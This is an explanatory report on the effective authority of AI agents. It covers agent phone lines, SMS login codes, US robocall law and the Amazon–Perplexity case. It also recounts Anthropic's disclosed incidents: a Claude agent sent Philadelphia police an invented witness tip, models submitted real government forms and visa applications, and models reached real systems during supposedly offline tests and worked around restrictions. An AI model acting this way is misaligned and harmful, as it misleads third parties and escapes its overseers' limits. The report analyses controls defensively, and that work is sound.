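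The first route is getting easier because providers now want agents as customers. Telnyx advertises that agents can set up voice and messaging directly, with "No tickets, no portals", according to Product Hunt's *ClawdTalk*. The stored key is probably the most common route on a personal computer. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly explains in Scientific American's *OpenClaw* that such agents need to read their owner's files and use the owner's credentials to be useful.

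Removing a tool is therefore different from removing every route to what the tool does. If G is the set of tools and credentials an agent holds, and R(G) is everything it can bring about with them in any number of steps, including by acquiring new credentials, then taking away the phone tool t prevents calls only if

call ∉ R(G \ {t})

A settings page shows the owner G. R(G) is the agent's effective authority, and no page lists it.

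By February, Finn had disabled the calling and told Henry to stop. When the podcast's hosts later asked to speak to the agent, he typed a request for a call. Henry confirmed that it remembered how, but then reported that the voice server was no longer running on Finn's Mac mini. Only the missing server prevented the call, because Finn's new request had overridden his instruction to stop. If the number and the keys were still in place, anyone who could start a program on that computer, possibly including Henry, could have restored the line.

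Finn praises OpenClaw because it tries another method when the first one fails. Owners value that persistence in ordinary work, but it also makes a missing tool a weak barrier. The October agents spent six hours without finding a phone line, so lacking an account, money and a key may be enough to stop an agent. But the researcher doesn't say what stopped them and apparently hadn't planned it, since they wrote that the agents couldn't place calls "yet".

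### Whether an agent should be able to call for help

If someone who lives alone collapses, an agent may be the only one to notice that they have stopped responding, and a call could save their life. Calls also have more everyday uses. In *Hello, this is Claude*, 0x4d44 describes teaching a coding agent to phone its owner when it gets stuck, so that work can continue while the owner is out walking.

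The difficulty is that silence is weak evidence, since people fall silent every night. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, B the benefit of help arriving and C the cost of a false alarm. Calling is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If help in a real emergency does a thousand times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the agent should call whenever p is above about 0.1%. If a healthy owner has one night in ten years when silence means an emergency, p is 1 in 3,650, or about 0.03%, which is too low to justify a call. An illness that made an emergency ten times as likely would raise p to almost 0.3%, which is high enough. These numbers are invented, but they show that the October agents' conclusion was not absurd, given what they knew.

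The calculation changes when many people have such agents. If each agent raised a false alarm on one quiet night in a hundred, a million agents would make 10,000 needless emergency calls a night. Real callers would wait longer, and dispatchers would learn to take calls from agents less seriously, raising C and lowering B.

Agents have contacted people needlessly. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to iMessage. He says it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts. With a phone line, it might have called those people instead.

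An agent could sensibly ring its owner first, then a friend or neighbour the owner has chosen, who would decide whether to call emergency services. A neighbour can knock on the door and answer a dispatcher's questions. Telnyx says its ClawdTalk lets an agent call and text only its owner, which covers the first step. Such a line might have ended the October search within a minute, although a phone that stayed quiet through more than 120 messages might not have rung either. People with a serious medical condition would do better with an alarm that detects a fall or a change in heartbeat, since either is stronger evidence of an emergency than unanswered messages.

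Software has to enforce limits on whom an agent can call. OpenClaw's calling feature lets the owner set a default number, but the tool accepts any other number the model supplies, so the default doesn't restrict calls. Twilio's 2024 code checks whether the program is allowed to call a number. If that check runs on the owner's computer, an agent that can edit files there could change it, so the check belongs with a broker or among the telephony provider's limits.

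A phone line also lets other people call the agent. Finn hesitated to let the podcast's hosts talk to Henry because they could inject instructions by voice, and his video had shown Henry following spoken orders to operate the computer. OpenClaw refuses incoming calls unless the owner enables them. It can also restrict the agent to reading and searching during live voice conversations, which is wise for any line that strangers can call.

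### A phone number as proof of identity

Services may use a phone number to verify identity when a person registers, logs in or resets a password. An agent with a phone line, or with access to its owner's texts, can take part in all three processes.

The official American guidance is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of its chapters, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, explains how a code sent by text or voice call works:

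1. The user starts to log in on one channel, such as a web page.
2. The service generates a random code of at least six digits and sends it over a second channel, in this case the phone network.
3. The user copies the code from the phone to the web page within ten minutes. It works only once.

A login code sent by text is meant to show that whoever is logging in controls the device that received it. NIST allows the text and the login session to be on the same device, provided the device doesn't pass information from one to the other without the user's participation. An agent breaks this condition when it reads the code in the owner's messages and types it into a browser without the owner's involvement. The code then shows only that the agent can read the owner's texts.

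Suppose Dana lets her assistant read her texts so that it can tell her when a parcel will arrive. If the assistant also has a browser, it can ask her email provider to reset her password, read the code and choose a new password. From her mailbox it can then reset the passwords of other accounts, so a permission that looks minor may give it access to her bank account. An injected instruction could start this process, so Dana is at risk even if her assistant would never do this unasked.

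Thieves have long exploited the same weakness by persuading a phone company to move a victim's number to their own SIM card. Researchers who studied these thefts found 17 websites where anyone who controlled the number could take over an account without the password. An agent that reads its owner's texts already has access to the messages those thieves wanted.

NIST classifies codes sent over the phone network as "restricted". Services that use them must offer alternatives and should look for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change or a number moved to another carrier. Neither sign would reveal an agent reading Dana's texts, because the number and SIM card are still hers. NIST also treats changing the registered number as adding a new means of login, which has its own requirements. This matters when an agent has its own number. If it could substitute that number for Dana's on an account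 where she is already logged in, it could keep receiving codes after she revoked its access to her texts.

An agent's own number is otherwise much safer than access to the owner's, because it opens none of the owner's existing accounts, but it does let the agent register new ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to create an email account, and tried and failed to get the money to buy one. Services ask for a number at registration partly because numbers cost money and are tedious to collect in bulk. That barrier weakens as providers begin selling numbers directly to agents.

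Dana could protect herself by switching her important accounts from text codes to a passkey or a physical security key, kept where her assistant cannot use it. She could also give the delivery company a separate number and let the assistant read the messages sent there. Filtering login codes out of the messages the assistant sees would help too, though a filter will miss codes in unfamiliar formats, and an assistant that answers her calls could hear a code read aloud. Private companies need not follow NIST's guidance, and some offer only text codes. If Dana's bank is one of them, her assistant should not be able to read any of her messages, and she will have to watch for the parcel herself.

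## Legal limits on AI phone calls and on agents using a customer's account

A telephony provider will place almost any call that its customer's key permits, and Amazon's website will accept an order from anyone logged in as a customer. Neither checks whether the person who answers wants to talk to a machine, or whether Amazon wants agents using its site. US law on automated calls gives the person who answers some control over such calls. Since November 2025, Amazon has been asking the courts for similar control over agents that use its customers' logins.

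### Consent to an artificial voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone service, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that the ruling applies even when a live person controls the voice. The Act therefore probably still covers an agent's call when the user listens in.

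Whether the caller needs consent depends on the type of phone line called. The table follows the Act's text in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, which exempts calls made for emergency purposes.

| Line called | Does an AI voice need consent? |
|---|---|
| Mobile phone | Yes |
| Home landline | Yes, unless the Commission has exempted that kind of call |
| Emergency line, including a hospital's or doctor's | Yes |
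| Patient's room in a hospital | Yes |
| Any service that charges the person called | Yes |
| Other business landline | Not under the Act itself |

For telemarketing, the consent must be in writing. A shop's agent, such as Luna, would need written consent before calling past customers' mobiles about a sale. An agent that calls to book a table is buying, so it needs only ordinary consent.

A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for their actual loss or $500, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the award if the caller broke the law knowingly. The loosely configured business account in the earlier cost example could start 3,600 calls in an hour. If they all went to mobile phones without consent, the damages at $500 per call would be $1.8 million, or up to $5.4 million if tripled, regardless of the account's prepaid balance.

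In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that trial courts hearing such suits need not follow the Commission's reading of the Act. A judge could in principle reject the Commission's ruling on AI voices, although the Act's word "artificial" describes them well.

The Commission can also loosen the consent rule. The advocacy group Club for Growth asked it in August 2026 to allow political robocalls to mobiles without consent, including calls with AI voices. In a National Consumer Law Center notice, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) warned of more unwanted calls and of fakes that mimic familiar voices. Cole (2026) reported in *FCC Making 'Zero' Plans To Ease Political Robocall Rules* that the Commission said on 20 October that it did not intend to propose the change before the November elections.

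Since 25 November 2026, the FCC has let callers name one method for withdrawing consent, such as pressing a key or visiting a website, and ignore requests made any other way, according to Dickinson Wright's *FCC Modifies Revocation Request Rules For Informational Robocalls* (2026). The caller must announce the method clearly. A person who only tells an AI caller to stop may therefore not have withdrawn consent, even if the agent understood the request.

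### A personal agent that phones a business

Muse and similar agents mostly call businesses. The Act directs the Commission to consider rules that would let businesses avoid calls that use artificial voices, but it does not itself require consent for such calls to an ordinary business landline. A restaurant with such a line probably has no claim under the consent rule if an agent calls once to book a table.

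Many small businesses, however, answer on a mobile, and the Act makes no exception for mobiles used for work. If Dana's assistant calls a hairdresser's mobile, it needs the hairdresser's consent. Read literally, the Act may also cover toll-free customer service lines, because the company pays for each call it receives. Muse may therefore still need consent for some calls, even though Meta lets it call only US businesses. Software could check a number's line type before dialling.

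The assistant's best defence is that a business consents to calls by advertising its number. The Commission has held since 1992 that people who knowingly give out a number have in effect invited calls to it, unless they say otherwise. A hairdresser who advertises a mobile number for bookings has probably consented to a booking call, though a court might decide that this consent does not cover artificial voices. If the hairdresser's website asks AI agents not to call, the defence fails. Consent is also doubtful for calls to friends, since a friend who gave Dana a number may not have expected a machine to use it.

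It is also unclear whether Dana, the company that runs her assistant, or both count as the caller. Terms like Cursor's leave it to the customer to get consent, but the hairdresser never agreed to those terms and so could still sue the company.

### Whether the caller must say it is an AI

Federal rules require a caller using an artificial voice to state, at the start of the message, which person or business is responsible for the call. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirms that the rules do not require the caller to say that the voice is artificial. An agent that gives its user's full name may therefore satisfy the rules without revealing that it is a machine.

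In that document, the Commission proposed that callers disclose an AI-generated voice at the beginning of each call, and asked whether a special tone would also help. The proposal would exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use such a voice to communicate. The Commission appears not to have adopted it. Its 2026 robocall orders changed other rules, according to summaries by the law firms Dickinson Wright and Kelley Drye (*Important "Robocall" Regulatory Updates*, 2026).

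The Act applies only to the party that places a call. When Muse calls a cable company whose own AI answers, the Act does not require the company's AI to identify itself.

Since January 2025, California has gone further by requiring callers to disclose when a recorded message uses an artificial voice, but the rule may not cover a live conversation with an AI agent.

In Australia, the clearer duty is to disclose recording. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a sales call to a Brisbane radio host from an AI that introduced itself as "Daniel". The host took several minutes to realise that Daniel was not a person. The AI did not at first disclose that it was an AI or that it was recording, although anyone who records a call in Australia must generally say so before the conversation begins. That rule would not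 require an announcement from an agent that keeps no recording. In the United States, the same sales call to a mobile would have needed the host's written consent, regardless of what the AI disclosed.

### Proof of the calling number

Callers can make a phone display a number that isn't theirs. To make this harder, US phone companies sign calls under a system known as STIR/SHAKEN:

1. The provider where the call starts attaches a signed statement of the calling number and of how far it can vouch for the caller's right to use it.
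2. The statement travels with the call, although older equipment that doesn't use internet technology can drop it.
3. The provider that delivers the call checks the signature. It can then mark the number as verified, label the call as suspicious or block it.

The statement gives one of three attestation levels.

| Level | What the signing provider knows |
|---|---|
| A, full | Who the customer is, and that the customer may use the number |
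| B, partial | Who the customer is, but not whether the customer may use the number |
| C, gateway | Only where the call entered its network |

An agent calling from a number its owner rents can properly receive level A, and so can a fraudster calling from a rented number. The signature shows who may use the number, not whether the caller is a machine or is telling the truth.

### The New Hampshire robocall

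On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with AI. Voters' phones displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was not involved.

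Lingo Telecom, the provider that put the calls onto the network, gave them level A attestation based on its customer's assurance, without checking that the customer had the right to use the number. The calls therefore carried valid signatures for a false claim, which made them harder for other providers to catch.

The Commission first sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company behind the calls, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024), and issued its ruling on AI voices within days. In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully. In September the Commission fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false number with intent to cause harm. A separate law forbids this, so the fine did not depend on the AI voice. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He said he would not pay the fine, and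 the government has to sue to collect it.

The case was easier than most, since Kramer admitted his part and lived in the United States. Even so, no one faced a penalty until after the vote. If Lingo had checked whether its customer was allowed to use that number, it would have discovered the false caller ID before anyone received a call.

### Amazon and the Comet browser

The AI company Perplexity released a browser called Comet in 2025. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon with the customer's own login. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser on the customer's computer then contacts Amazon.

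Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the release that Perplexity's agents could not use the store, but Amazon could not easily enforce the ban. Browsers send websites a short text, the user-agent string, that names the software in use. A string identifying the Assistant would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to use one.

Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and lets a victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year sue. Since Amazon filed the case, the advantage has shifted between the two sides.

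| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | Federal district court, California | Bars Comet's agent from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continues |
| By 17 March | Ninth Circuit appeals court | Pauses the ban |
| 4 August | Ninth Circuit | Cancels the ban |
| 10 September | Ninth Circuit | Leaves its August ruling in place after Amazon asks the full court to reconsider |
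| Reported 1 December | District court | Dismisses parts of Amazon's amended suit and lets claims about iPhones and iPads proceed |

In March, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon" (MediaPost, *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). Under her ruling, a customer could not authorize an agent to use an account if the service had refused it access. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*).

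On appeal, Perplexity argued that its computers had never accessed Amazon's. It compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, saying that Apple does not visit an online shop when Safari fills in a customer's address and payment details. It also argued that any intent was the user's, because software has none.

Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant's steps, whereas Safari does not decide what to do next. It relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Like Perplexity, Power Ventures had argued that users had given it permission.

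The appeals court sided with Perplexity. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool the customer uses to access Amazon. Perplexity did not itself access Amazon merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. *Power Ventures* did not settle the question, because the court in that case had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook.

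The court also worried that if Perplexity had committed a crime by helping customers shop, the customers might have committed one too by assisting Perplexity. Courts interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and Smith doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise people using a browser. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

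The concern for customers is the most persuasive part of the opinion. Its account of who acts is weaker. The ruling depends heavily on which computer contacts Amazon, which reveals little about who controls the purchase, because the customer states a goal while Perplexity's servers choose the steps. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested instead that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", as quoted by Stockopedia, and that Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers, but he joined the August ruling.

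### Agents that run in the cloud

Unlike Comet, Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's servers contact the store when Muse shops. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such direct connections, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that they may lead to a different result. The August ruling therefore protects Meta less than it protects Perplexity.

This advice can conflict with good security. A credential broker on a company's servers keeps the customer's password away from the agent, but it connects directly to the service. An agent in the customer's own browser may be legally safer for its maker, but it shares that browser with every other account the customer is logged in to there.

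Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent on 20 September 2026, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that users saw a notice that an unauthorized agent had violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that the agent uses stored passwords without seeing them. Both statements can be true, because Meta's systems can store a password without showing it to the model.

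### The contract with the customer

Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A contract binds those who agreed to it, so Amazon could act most directly against the customer, such as by closing the account. Suing customers would be unattractive, and to sue an agent's maker, Amazon would have to show that the maker also agreed to the terms or broke some other duty.

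According to Ropes & Gray, LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the anti-hacking law but later won a claim that hiQ had breached its user agreement. The case ended in 2022 with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent ban on the conduct LinkedIn had sued over.

Amazon moved in the same direction with its amended complaint of 21 September, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity employees who had tinkered with the tool, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according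 to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). No court has finally decided whether an agent may use a willing customer's login against the service's wishes. For now, Comet may continue to shop on Amazon, though Amazon may try to block it.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

The service and the account holder set the scope of an agent's credentials, and that scope protects them. Someone the agent calls, such as a hairdresser, has no part in setting it. The law gives her a right not to receive certain calls and lets her claim money if she does. It can also make a company pay for harm its agent caused while using valid credentials, which gives the company a reason to narrow what those credentials allow.

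But the person called has to know whom to sue, and a false number may hide the caller. If the caller is a person running OpenClaw at home, there may be no company to sue. Under the telephone Act, the Commission generally has one year from a violation to begin penalty proceedings, or four years if the violation was intentional.

The Act covers callers abroad who phone people in the United States, though distance is a bigger obstacle in practice than in law. *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in a dispute over data collection, a New York judge refused to let the company Oxylabs out of a suit by Reddit just because it is based in Lithuania. But Oxylabs is an established business with a known address. If a court rules against an anonymous caller overseas, the hairdresser is still unlikely to receive any money.

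Regulators therefore also put duties on phone companies, which are easier to find. Unlike a lawsuit, these duties apply before a call goes out. Every US voice provider must register in a Commission database and describe how it avoids carrying unlawful robocalls. Kelley Drye reports that providers must now recertify their entries by 1 March each year and face higher penalties for false ones.

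## The Philadelphia police tip: harm through a public form

On 18 July 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a public web form. The form required no password or key, so narrower credentials would not have stopped the agent. Many websites accept text from anyone in this way, whereas a phone company can check who its customer is before it connects a call.

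The main first-hand source is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The Philadelphia Police Department released its own statement first, for transparency, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

### An invented witness

Anthropic was running an automated test in which the agent made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then performed them. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about unsolved killings. The agent filled in and submitted the tip form.

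Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* quotes the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case." The agent claimed to remember seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It also asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but left the optional name and contact fields blank.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic thinks, based on the transcript, that the agent was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic says further analysis may change this view. The explanation is plausible because the agent's whole job was to make up examples. The agent's intent made no difference to the police, who received a witness statement with nothing to mark it as a test.

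The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The ban on destructive submissions came closest to covering the tip, because a false sighting can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. But "destructive" more readily suggests deleting or breaking something. Leaving the name and contact fields blank complied with the ban on personal data, but it also made the message look like it came from a witness who wanted to stay anonymous.

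CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) describes the tip as the first known case of its kind. The vending agent's report to the FBI was never sent outside a simulation. CNA adds that in Pennsylvania it is generally a misdemeanour for "a person" to knowingly give the police a false report. That law fits this case poorly because a model wrote the report and nobody at Anthropic knew about it for more than two months.

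### From the tip to the notice

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | The agent submits the tip |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip and stops the automated test |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police, by the police's account |
| 8 October | Police and company representatives meet |
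| 9 October | The police and Anthropic publish their accounts |

Sources disagree about when Anthropic notified the police. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that it did so on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks, and Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the same date in PhillyVoice. The police department's date is probably right for the first contact, since the department separately describes a meeting the next day. The 8th may be the date of that meeting or of a more formal notice.

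According to the police's dates, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They could not have shortened it themselves because they did not know an AI had written the tip. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic contacted them.

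The order in which Anthropic searched its records helps explain the 72 days. According to a passage from its report quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), the company started with cybersecurity tests, then extended the review to tests with intended internet access. In that second group, it looked first for incidents as serious as break-ins and only later for milder cases. A search for break-ins was unlikely to find a polite message in a public form. The message had not triggered an alert in July either, because the test allowed the agent to use live websites and the agent had broken no explicit rule.

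The nine-day delay is harder to defend. Anthropic may have needed time to work out why the agent had sent the tip, but it could have told the police on the first day that the tip was false. If detectives had been working on it, they would have lost those nine days as well.

President Trump's new AI task force told companies on 9 October that they must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. PJ Media notes that the task force did not specify a penalty for failing to report an incident.

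### What the spam filter did

The police site's spam filter flagged the tip, so nobody forwarded it to the Real-Time Crime Center, the unit that vets tips for investigators. The police have not explained why the filter caught it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The filter may have reacted to the wording, the missing contact details or something about the connection. Without knowing the reason, nobody can tell whether the filter would catch another false tip.

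A stricter filter would risk blocking real tips, because a frightened witness might also send a vague, anonymous message. The police would rather read many useless tips than miss one that identifies a killer. The site could instead require a confirmed email address or phone number, but that would deter witnesses who want to stay anonymous, and an agent with its own mailbox, like Muse, could still pass the check.

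The case matters partly because such mistakes may not stay rare. In Lior's example, agents carry out a million tasks a day and make a certain kind of mistake once in 10,000 tasks, which comes to 100 mistakes a day. If the receiving sites' filters caught nine in ten of these, ten a day would still get through. Each false tip that reaches an investigator takes time from real cases, much as a needless emergency call occupies a dispatcher.

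### Government forms

Other Claude models also submitted forms to real offices. In one evaluation, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, it went to the real government website and submitted the real form. Mint reports that this happened several times during the evaluation.

In a different evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to fill out a form but stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

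The State Department separately confirmed that an Anthropic model had sent 20 applications for nonimmigrant (temporary) visas through the department's website. One arrived in May 2026 and 19 in August 2026, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which draws on the Washington Post. PJ Media dates the 19 to August 2025, probably by mistake. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. It also found that the model had not compromised its systems.

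Anthropic did not name the agency behind the practice form, so it is unclear whether the visa applications came from that evaluation. If the 2026 date is correct, most of the applications arrived after Anthropic had begun its review and stopped its cybersecurity tests. Other evaluations still had live internet access in August.

Anthropic's report also covers models that ran commands on an outside server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of a web tool.

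Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The practice form is a clear example, but the police tip is not, because the agent met no obstacle. It had an open-ended task, a working form and a list of bans that did not mention forms. Training a model to stop when it meets an obstacle should reduce cases like the practice form, but it may do little to prevent another false tip.

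### Why narrower credentials would not have helped

If K is the set of credentials an agent holds and N is the set of websites it can reach, then what the agent can do on the web is

E(K, N) = A(K, N) ∪ P(N)

Here A(K, N) is everything its credentials allow on those sites, and P(N) is everything the sites allow any visitor to do. Taking away all the agent's credentials leaves

E(∅, N) = P(N)

The police tip belongs to P(N). Token exchange, expiry dates and credential brokers all reduce A(K, N), so none of them would have affected the tip. The deployer has to shrink N or control what the agent can send to the sites in N. Rules on tool calls, like Progent's, could control what the agent sends, since they apply whether or not a call uses a credential, but someone would first have to write a rule about submitting forms.

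Anthropic could have enforced much of its list of bans by withholding credentials. An agent without passwords cannot log in to existing accounts, and one without a card or stored payment details can buy very little. Without an email address or phone number, it would also struggle to create new accounts. But withholding credentials does not stop an agent from submitting forms that are open to anyone, which is also where the list was weakest.

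The police cannot easily require a credential. Their site is open so that people who distrust the police, or fear a suspect, can still report what they saw. A login would make the site much less useful. Many other public forms are open for similar reasons.

### Five ways to limit an agent on the web

The table compares five limits that do not depend on credentials, assuming the deployer enforces four of them in software and adds the fifth, the longer deny list, to the agent's instructions.

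| Limit | The police tip | The real government form | Main cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer deny list | Probably prevented | Less certain | Small |
| Allow list of sites | Prevented, unless the police site is on the list | Prevented, if the real site is not on the list | The agent cannot use unlisted sites |
| Read-only web access | Prevented | Prevented | No bookings, orders or applications |
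| Simulated copy | Prevented, if the agent cannot leave it | Prevented, on the same condition | Copies take work and differ from real sites |
| No internet | Prevented | Prevented | No current information and no online tasks |

Anthropic could have added "never submit a form" to the deny list. Lior doubts this approach works in general, because instructions are never complete and the model treated any action not on the list as acceptable. A human worker with the same list would have known not to send the police an invented sighting.

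The other cases support her doubts. Haiku submitted forms even in the evaluation that explicitly told it to stop before submitting, so a rule against submitting can fail even when it covers the right action. A ban on forms also misses other ways to affect a website, such as typing into a chat window or clicking a rating that the site records immediately. Taken literally, the ban would also block search boxes, which are forms.

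Software could enforce a deny list of sites, but that list would have the same problem of omissions. A cautious deployer might block every address ending in ".gov", which is reserved for American government bodies. That rule would block the State Department's site but not the Philadelphia police tip site, which has a ".com" address.

Lior would rather tell agents what they may do. The drawbacks of an allow list of sites depend heavily on the task. An agent that files expenses needs only two or three sites, so it would lose almost nothing. Anthropic's test drew pages at random from the web, so an allow list would have required choosing and checking the pages in advance. A few thousand checked pages might have served nearly as well, though with less variety and more work.

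An allow list of sites also doesn't restrict what the agent does on them. If an agent needs the State Department's site to look up visa rules, the list has to include it, and the agent can then submit an application there.

Read-only access addresses that gap. Browsers normally fetch pages with GET requests and submit most forms with POST requests. Software between the agent and the internet can allow GET requests and refuse POST requests. The agent could then have read about the homicide and typed a tip into the form, but the tip would never have left Anthropic's systems.

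The distinction is imperfect because website designers do not always follow it. Some sites use POST for harmless searches, which the software would block, while others cancel a subscription or confirm an order when a visitor opens a link. Text can also leak through the addresses the agent requests. These flaws are tolerable for an agent that only does research. With read-only access, however, Dana's assistant could find a free table but not book it.

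A simulated copy of a website lets an agent practise the whole task, including the final submission, without reaching anyone. This works well for testing a single government form. But someone has to build the copy and update it when the real site changes, and a model that does well on tidy copies may do worse on real websites. Copying randomly chosen pages is harder, because a saved page does not include the software that handles submissions.

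In the practice-form case, Anthropic had a safe copy of the form, but the model could also reach the real one, so a loading error led to a real submission. With an allow list containing only the copy's address, the model would have failed the task instead, which is a much better outcome for a test.

Removing all internet access prevents every submission, including kinds nobody has thought of, but it also prevents anyone from measuring how well a model searches the live web or handles an unfamiliar site. Search Engine Journal notes that the public web search benchmarks developers use to compare models run on the live internet by default, so a company that tests offline gives up some comparisons with its competitors. Customers would lose more, since an agent without internet access cannot shop, book or look anything up.

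### Tests that were supposed to be offline

An offline test must also actually be offline. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One model stopped when it realised that its target was a real organisation. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), adds a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed, and reports that a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.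 Telling a model that it is offline does not restrict its access, and may make it less cautious, because a model that believes the statement has reason to treat every system it finds as part of the exercise.

A deployer can easily check for this mistake before the model starts by having a program inside the test environment try to reach an outside address, and cancelling the test if it succeeds. Anthropic added a check that runs during the test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes it as a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect. It checks whether a model has unexpectedly obtained internet access or is trying to escape the test environment. If so, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Detecting unexpected access would not have stopped the police tip, because that agent was meant to be online.

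### Anthropic's cutoff

On 9 October Anthropic extended its ban on live internet access to all its internal evaluations. The ban had previously covered only cybersecurity tests and some others the company considered high-risk. The ban will last until Anthropic has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch behaviour like this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) described the tighter limits as still in force on 5 December. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

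The cutoff is a reasonable choice for a company that has just learned how long its monitoring can miss a false police tip. Anthropic loses some measurements because it has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. That burden falls on Anthropic rather than on the people who receive tips and visa applications, who never agreed to take part in the tests.

Anthropic has also introduced tools that automatically detect and block such actions. They run during most of its evaluations and most internal use of agents, and they blocked every reported case in the company's tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. A tool that blocked every form submission would also have blocked them all, so the result means little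 without a figure for how much legitimate work the tools interrupt.

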